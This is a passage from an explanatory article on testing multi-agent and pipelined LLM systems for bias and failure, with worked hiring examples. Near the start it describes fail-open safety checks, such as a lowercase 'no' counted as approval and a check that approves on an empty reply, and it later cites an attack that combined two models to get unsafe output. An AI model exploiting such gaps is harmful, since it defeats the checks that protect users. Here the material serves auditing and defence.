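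For each call, one AI agent worked out what the program ought to check, without seeing the code, and another listed what it actually checks. Human reviewers then examined the results. About 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, but only 5.3% had all the expected checks, and the median call had a third of them. Programs often checked whether a reply had the right format but not whether its content was acceptable.

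One system, STORM, prompts a model to say whether a topic is appropriate by answering "Yes." or "No.". The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. In Gemini CLI, a coding agent, an optional safety check approves an action if the request to the model fails or the reply is empty or unreadable.

The same mistake in hiring software could create a disparity. Suppose a program rejects an applicant whenever it can't read the model's verdict. If the model answers in the wrong format more often when a résumé isn't in English, the program will reject more applicants with non-English résumés, even though the model never rated them as worse. Testing the model's judgement on its own would miss this disparity, because the program around the model causes it.

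The 5.3% is less alarming than it sounds, because other analysts might have expected somewhat different checks, and Weng and colleagues judged only 17% of the gaps technically exploitable. They traced the most important gaps to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, and 23 of these fixes had no known bypass. Most of the systems were coding agents, research tools and general assistants, and the study didn't look for unequal treatment of groups.

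People are also unlikely to notice many of these errors, because 71% of the outputs were used only by programs or other models. In six systems, models passed text to one another in chains of up to 12 steps.

### Inputs that nobody can describe

The main objection to compositional verification is that a contract needs a precise assumption, and nobody can write one for the inputs of a language model. An engineer can specify that a set isn't empty, but not what counts as an ordinary résumé. Small changes that no one would think to mention, such as replacing line breaks with spaces, can change which résumés a retriever selects.

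Language models can't yet write these specifications reliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a proof based on a wrong translation would still give false assurance.

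An engineer can avoid part of the problem by restricting what passes between components. Suppose a summariser has to reduce each résumé to a score from 1 to 5 and one of four levels of experience, and the next model sees nothing else. That model has only 20 possible inputs. A tester can run it many times on each to estimate the pass rates, then calculate the ratio for any pool from the number of people in each category. An employer can then check the assumption by counting, as with the strong and mixed labels.

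The restriction prevents the second model from correcting a bad score or noticing anything the summariser left out. It also moves the problem to the summariser, which still reads free text. But the employer then has one component that is hard to specify instead of five, and can concentrate its testing there.

A developer can instead keep the free text and make the assumption statistical, for example by promising that a component works for 99% of résumés like those in a test set. Bensalem and colleagues take this approach but acknowledge that it's still unclear how to estimate such probabilities when successive cases aren't independent, or how to keep a guarantee when conditions drift from those of the test. Drift is likely in hiring, since applicants change how they write when they learn what gets them past a screen.

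Software can also check assumptions while the system runs. ContrAgent reports separately when an agent breaks its guarantee and when its environment breaks the assumption. A hiring pipeline could check each pool of candidates against the next stage's assumption and pause when the pool doesn't meet it. This wouldn't make the result fair, but the employer would learn that the guarantee no longer applied before the next stage rejected anyone. The check can cover only properties that someone has thought to measure, so a pool could pass and still differ in a way that affects the next model's decisions.

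## Component tests that predict the whole system

Most of the isolated tests in the eight cases missed the bias because the tester held something fixed that changed once the components ran together.

| System | What the isolated test held fixed | What would have revealed the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hiring screens in a row | The pool of applicants | Pass rates among people who passed the first screen |
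| Team selection, then promotion | The cohort | Promotion chances of similar people on different teams |
| Ranking by a product of scores | The other model's score | Both scores for each item, compared by group |
| Retriever and language model | The document | The bias of the answers as the bias of the documents varies |
| Predictor checked by a judge | How often the judge decides | The judge's verdicts on many cases where the predictions disagree |
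| Models in a line | Earlier reasoning | How a judgement changes when the model reads other models' reasons |
| Three models in a discussion | Peers' votes | How often a model changes its answer after seeing others, for each group |
| Groups playing the naming game | Memory | Choices after many different histories |

An employer could make most of these measurements without running the whole system. But several need real output from a neighbouring component, so a vendor can't make those alone.

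### A test plan

These measurements can be turned into a plan for testing a pipeline:

1. Run each component on the inputs it will really receive, including the earlier components' mistakes.
2. Record every decision case by case, along with the person's group, to show how the decisions coincide.
3. Vary the bias of the inputs and plot each component's response curve.
4. If agents see one another's answers, measure how far each one moves towards a majority.
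5. Replace one component at a time and rerun the same cases.
6. Run the components in pairs.
7. Predict the disparity of the whole system, write the prediction down, and only then measure it on new cases.

### Real inputs and case-by-case records

The same component can help or harm depending on what it receives. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a language model solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solve them again after reading another model's solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

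A tester who records each answer before and after can separate the two effects:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × γ

Here p is the accuracy before the step, c is the share of wrong answers the step corrects, and γ is the share of right answers it makes wrong. For Llama, this gives 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272, or about −0.16.

These rates vary with the type of problem. Reitich used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the original mix of difficulty, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by less than one percentage point on average. When the mix changed, the average error rose to 7.1 points, while predictions that used separate rates for each level of difficulty were off by 3.8. A hiring screen changes the mix of people who reach the next stage, so a tester should estimate rates separately for each demographic group and, if there is enough data,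 for each kind of résumé.

Reitich also tested whether the rates for two successive steps can be combined. Combining them assumes that the second step treats all correct answers from the first step alike, however the first step reached them. On a new batch with six types of problem, the combined rates predicted the final accuracy for each type to within about 6 points when the rates were specific to that type, and to within about 12 points when they weren't.

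### Response curves and conformity

To draw a response curve for a second hiring screen, a tester can build pools in which the share of women with strong résumés is 0, 5, 10 or 20 percentage points below the share of men. The tester then measures the same gap among the people whom the screen passes. If the results fall on a straight line for each stage, the tester can put one line into the next:

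final gap = c₃ + s₃ × (c₂ + s₂ × gap after stage 1)

Here s is the slope of a stage's line, and c is the gap the stage produces from a balanced pool. Suppose c₂ is 2 points, s₂ is 0.5, c₃ is 1 point and s₃ is 0.8. A gap of 10 points after stage 1 becomes 7 points after stage 2 and 6.6 after stage 3. The method needs the same scale at every stage, and it is reliable only within the range of inputs that the tester tried.

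Agents that see one another's answers need a test of conformity as well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how often an agent chose one of two opinions when it saw majorities of different sizes. They fitted the results with

P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where P(m) is the chance that the agent chooses the first opinion. This is the curve from Okawa's equation, with m and h as before, but here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. A group can stay stuck on the opinion its members lean against only if β is above the critical point of 1 and the size of the lean is below

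h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

If β is 2, the limit is about 0.27, so a group whose members have a lean of 0.2 could stay stuck on the opinion they don't prefer, while a group with a lean of 0.4 would return to the one they do.

De Marzo and colleagues then tested the prediction on nine language models, with 20 pairs of opinions for each. For each pair, they started ten groups in which 95% of the agents held the opinion the model leaned against. The limit correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed stuck from those whose groups recovered. But the agents had no memory, and the opinions were about topics such as energy policy, so the experiment didn't measure how agents treat different people.

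Testers can't assume that agents conform strongly to one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a grid where each saw the answers of its four nearest neighbours. In the models tested, agents agreed mostly because they each leaned toward the same answer on their own. Showing such agents fewer of each other's answers would do little to reduce their bias.

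### What pairs can miss

Testing components in pairs shows whether their decisions coincide, but it can miss effects that need three components. Suppose groups A and B each contain four equally common kinds of applicant, and every applicant faces three screens. In group A, one kind passes all three screens, and each of the others passes only one, a different one for each kind. In group B, one kind fails all three screens, and each of the others fails only one, again a different one for each kind. In both groups, half the applicants pass any given screen and a quarter pass any given pair, but a quarter of group A passes all three screens and no one in group B does.

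In both groups, each screen passes half the applicants and any two screens together pass a quarter. But all three together pass a quarter of group A and nobody in group B. Real screens are unlikely to produce such an extreme pattern, but it shows why a tester should still run the whole pipeline at the end.

### A pipeline with three stages

Suppose a résumé screen, a skills test and an interview model run in sequence, and each passes half the applicants in both groups when an auditor runs it on all applicants.

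| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pass rate of each stage on all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Final passes predicted from these averages | 125 | 125 |
| Pass rate at stage 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate at stage 2 among those who passed stage 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Pass rate at stage 3 among those who passed stage 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Final passes predicted from these conditional rates | 360 | 210 |

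The isolated averages predict a ratio of 1 between the groups, while the conditional rates predict 210/360, or 0.58. The averages also greatly underestimate how many people pass, because multiplying them assumes that the stages decide independently. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) makes the same point about software that calculates value-added tax, where one wrong classification can affect several later steps.

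By arithmetic, the conditional rates must reproduce the result for the applicants on whom the auditor measured them, so a fair test needs new applicants. With another 1,000 applicants from each group, sampling error alone would put the new ratio between about 0.47 and 0.72 in 95% of cases. A result outside that range would suggest that the applicants or a component had changed.

### What the tests cost

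A company that considers ten models for each of three positions could build 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 systems, but it would need to measure only 30 response curves, one for each model in each position. Measuring these curves with 2,000 applicants at each of five levels of input bias takes 30 × 5 × 2,000 = 300,000 model calls.

Running all 1,000 systems on the same 2,000 applicants takes 6 million calls. A tester who stores and reuses each stage's output needs ten first-stage runs, 100 second-stage runs and 1,000 third-stage runs, or about 2.2 million calls.

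Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, suggest combinatorial interaction testing, which covers combinations of a few choices without trying every system. For example, the company could number its models from 0 to 9 and set the third model's number to the last digit of the sum of the first two. The resulting 100 systems include every pair of models in every two positions, and testing them takes at most 600,000 calls. The method relies on most problems involving only a few components at a time. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has established this for systems of agents.

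### Why interactions need more data

Two components interact if the effect of replacing one depends on which version of the other is in use. Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting the effect of one replacement.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new second stage changes the gap between men's and women's pass rates. With separate samples, the tester has to compare four rates: men and women under the old stage, and men and women under the new one. If the rates are near 50%, detecting a change of five percentage points at the 5% level with 80% power requires samples of

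n = 7.85 × 4 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 3,140

or 12,560 people altogether. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power, and 0.25 is the variance of a decision that is equally likely to go either way.

To find out whether the change depends on the third stage, the tester has to compare eight rates, four with the old third stage and four with a new one. Each sample then needs

n = 7.85 × 8 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 6,280

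people, for a total of 50,240, or four times as many. If the interaction is only half as large, at 2.5 points, the total rises to about 201,000, which is 16 times the original number.

Running the same applicants through every version greatly reduces the number needed. If each replacement changes 10% of decisions, about 630 men and 630 women are enough to detect a five-point change from one replacement. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 1,260 of each, assuming the changes in decisions are unrelated. It also requires running four versions of the pipeline instead of two, so the tester needs four times as many runs.

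Many effects of connecting agents may be too small to detect without such care. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

### Predictions that researchers checked

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closest to carrying out the full plan, although they studied factual errors instead of bias. They had groups of agents answer questions that require facts from several documents. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and used another language model to score how much each agent's input and output changed.

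For each agent, they fitted two matrices. One describes how the planted error and other agents' outputs combine to change the agent's input:

change in input = A × (planted error and changes in earlier outputs)

The other describes how the agent responds:

change in output = M × change in input

The prediction for new questions started from the measured size of the planted error and went through the agents in order, using the predicted change in each agent's output to calculate the next agent's input. It didn't use what the agents actually wrote along the way.

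The test covered six arrangements, including a line, a vote and a debate, with three sizes of Qwen model. The predicted and measured effects had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means identical ordering. A simpler method that fitted the final change directly to the planted error reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. The average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A company could use such a model to choose the most robust arrangement, but couldn't rely on the model to show that a disparity stays under a legal threshold. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates, and another 50 improved them only slightly.

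*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that measuring single steps can be useful even for a very long task. Before an expensive run on a disk-moving puzzle, its researchers estimated the success rate per step from a random sample of steps. They knew the correct input and answer for each step, and the error rate stayed stable as they added disks. Judgements about job applicants rarely come with known correct inputs and answers, or with a stable error rate.

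Other predictions have failed. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that splitting a task among several stages could lower accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points, because later stages no longer received the original problem. The paper also preregistered a rule that used the types of hand-off and receiving stage to predict which stage would lose accuracy, but a sealed test refuted it. The rule relied on broad categories, whereas the successful predictions used measurements of the particular components.

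None of these studies predicted a disparity between demographic groups. The nearest example is Okawa's prediction of how groups of different models would vote.

### Whether only whole-system tests will do

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the system instead of its components. The tester assembles all the agents as they will run in practice and lets them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) takes a similar position, because an agent can meet its own specification and still cause harm when another agent responds to it unexpectedly.

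Richard and colleagues describe good evidence for this concern. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker combined two language models. Each model alone produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time, but the combination did so 43% of the time.

Component tests can also underestimate how well the whole system will work. *Imaging-101* (2026) had agents write programs for scientific imaging. On 22 tasks, Claude 4.6 Opus had a sound plan but its individual functions failed their tests. It still completed 8 of these tasks because it could correct errors when the program ran. Other programs failed because their parts didn't fit together, even though the plan and functions had both passed.

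Whole-system testing also has problems, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run because the results vary. Agents adapt to one another and to their surroundings, so a test in a simplified environment may not show what happens in use. Testing one system also gives little guidance about the other 999 that a company could build from the same models.

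Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 testing practices, set out two conditions for using evidence about components to support claims about a system:

- A component must behave in the system much as it did in the test, so that any differences are limited and testers can trace them to how they connected it.
- Testers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from its components and the specified interactions between them.

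They argue that agents weaken both conditions, because one agent's input is text that another agent writes at run time. The tester doesn't have that text in advance, and nobody has fully specified how the next agent will interpret it.

The more successful cases came closer to meeting the conditions because their components passed on a narrow range of outputs. In the commercial recommender, each model contributed a score, and retraining the three models separately removed most of the gap. In the retrieval systems, the language model received one document whose bias the researchers had scored, and the bias of its answers varied linearly with that score. The agents in Okawa's groups told each other which of two options they had chosen. In each case, a tester could cover most of the relevant inputs, and the connections between components stayed the same.

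The conditions are harder to meet when agents exchange free text, build up memories or choose which other agents to consult. The conditions can also fail in a simple pipeline if a component, like the judge in the school experiment, matters only in rare cases.

The retrieval researchers had to run the embedder and language model together to find the slope of the line, and Yu and colleagues measured their agents inside the working system, so these successes don't show that isolated tests are enough. The best approach is therefore to measure components inside the system, or on faithful copies of the inputs it would send them, and then run the whole system to check the prediction. Where agents exchange free text or remember past cases, more of the budget should go to that final check.

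### Finding the cause of a failure

If the measured disparity is larger than predicted, or a deployed system is found to be unfair, the employer has to find out why. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles: the records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify among many, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two but not the third.

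The three-stage pipeline illustrates the third obstacle. The ratio between the groups' pass rates is 1 at the first stage, 0.75 at the second and about 0.78 at the third, so the disparity appears to come from the last two stages. Suppose each stage would make the same decision about a person in any order. If the employer put the interview model first, its ratio would become 1, and the disparity would appear to come from the other stages although no component had changed. The same people would pass all three stages, and the final ratio would still be 0.58.

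Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, offer a method for the second obstacle. For each component, the tester writes a rule about how its output should respond to a harmless change in the input. For instance, adding light fog to a photograph shouldn't make an object detector find new objects. The tester runs the system with and without the change, compares the records and calculates

FC = failed runs in which the component broke its rule / all failed runs

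A component's share of the blame is its FC divided by the sum of the components' FCs. If one component broke its rule in 80 of 100 failed runs and the other did so in 40, their FCs are 0.8 and 0.4, and their shares are two-thirds and one-third.

Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a railway inspection system in which an object detector finds signs and signals and passes them to specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of image damage they list. Under fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. These figures may be the rates at which each component broke its rule. They can't be the shares that the formula defines, because shares should add up to 1, and these add up to 0.85 under fog and only 0.25 under one kind of noise.

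The method also estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers to within two percentage points. It identified the wrong model as the least accurate, though the two weakest models differed by only 0.16 points.

A hiring auditor could adapt the method by changing the name on a résumé and finding the first component whose output changes. This test would find a summariser that describes the same career differently for men and women. It wouldn't explain the gap in the three-stage pipeline if no stage reacts to names, because no component would break its rule. Chowdhury and D'Souza also point out that their records show which deviations occur together but don't prove what caused them.

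An early component can cause errors that only become visible later. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that, in the pipelines it examined, most failures that later stages couldn't repair came from a flawed plan at the first stage. When GPT-4o wrote the plans, it introduced errors in 11% of cases on code generation and 40% on the hardest benchmark.

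Yu and colleagues' matrices can help separate a faulty agent from the agents it affects. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, then subtracted the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents' declines could explain. This identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, versus 43% when they compared the declines directly.

### What to retest after a change

Suppose the employer in the three-stage example replaces the skills test with one that passes 80% of the people who reach it in each group. In group A, 400 people still reach the interview and 360 still pass. In group B, 400 people reach the interview instead of 300. If the employer assumes the old pass rate of 70% still applies, it will expect 280 of them to pass, for a ratio of 0.78.

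But the extra 100 people may do worse in the interview. If only 30 of them pass, group B has 240 final passes and the ratio is 0.67. The new test treats both groups equally and the interview model hasn't changed, yet the prediction is wrong because the interview model receives different people.

When components run in sequence, the employer needs to test the new component and then measure every later one on the inputs it now receives. Earlier components don't need new tests unless they receive feedback from later ones. A later component's response curve remains valid if the new inputs are within the range the tester covered. If that component has a contract, the employer can check whether the new pool meets the contract's assumption. In a discussion, one new member changes what every other member reads, so the employer has to test the whole group again.

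A new prompt can matter as much as a new model. In *The Decomposition Tax*, changing one stage's instruction increased the accuracy loss from 4.5 to 36.5 percentage points.

Replacing one component can also stop two components from working together, even if each works well alone. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, reviewed 150 incidents in working AI systems. In one incident, a routine job switched the embedder for the documents but not the one for the questions. The system kept retrieving documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. On average, incidents in which a system kept running but gave bad results took 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

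Removing a faulty agent may not undo its influence. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, but the group kept the added agents' opinion. An employer who removes a biased agent from a discussion should therefore retest the remaining agents with their shared history intact, and again after clearing it.

Agents that keep memories can change even when nobody replaces any part of the system. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system from when it passed its tests and regularly giving it the same inputs as the live system. For a hiring system, the employer could compare each group's pass rate in the two versions and repeat the component tests when a group's rates begin to differ.
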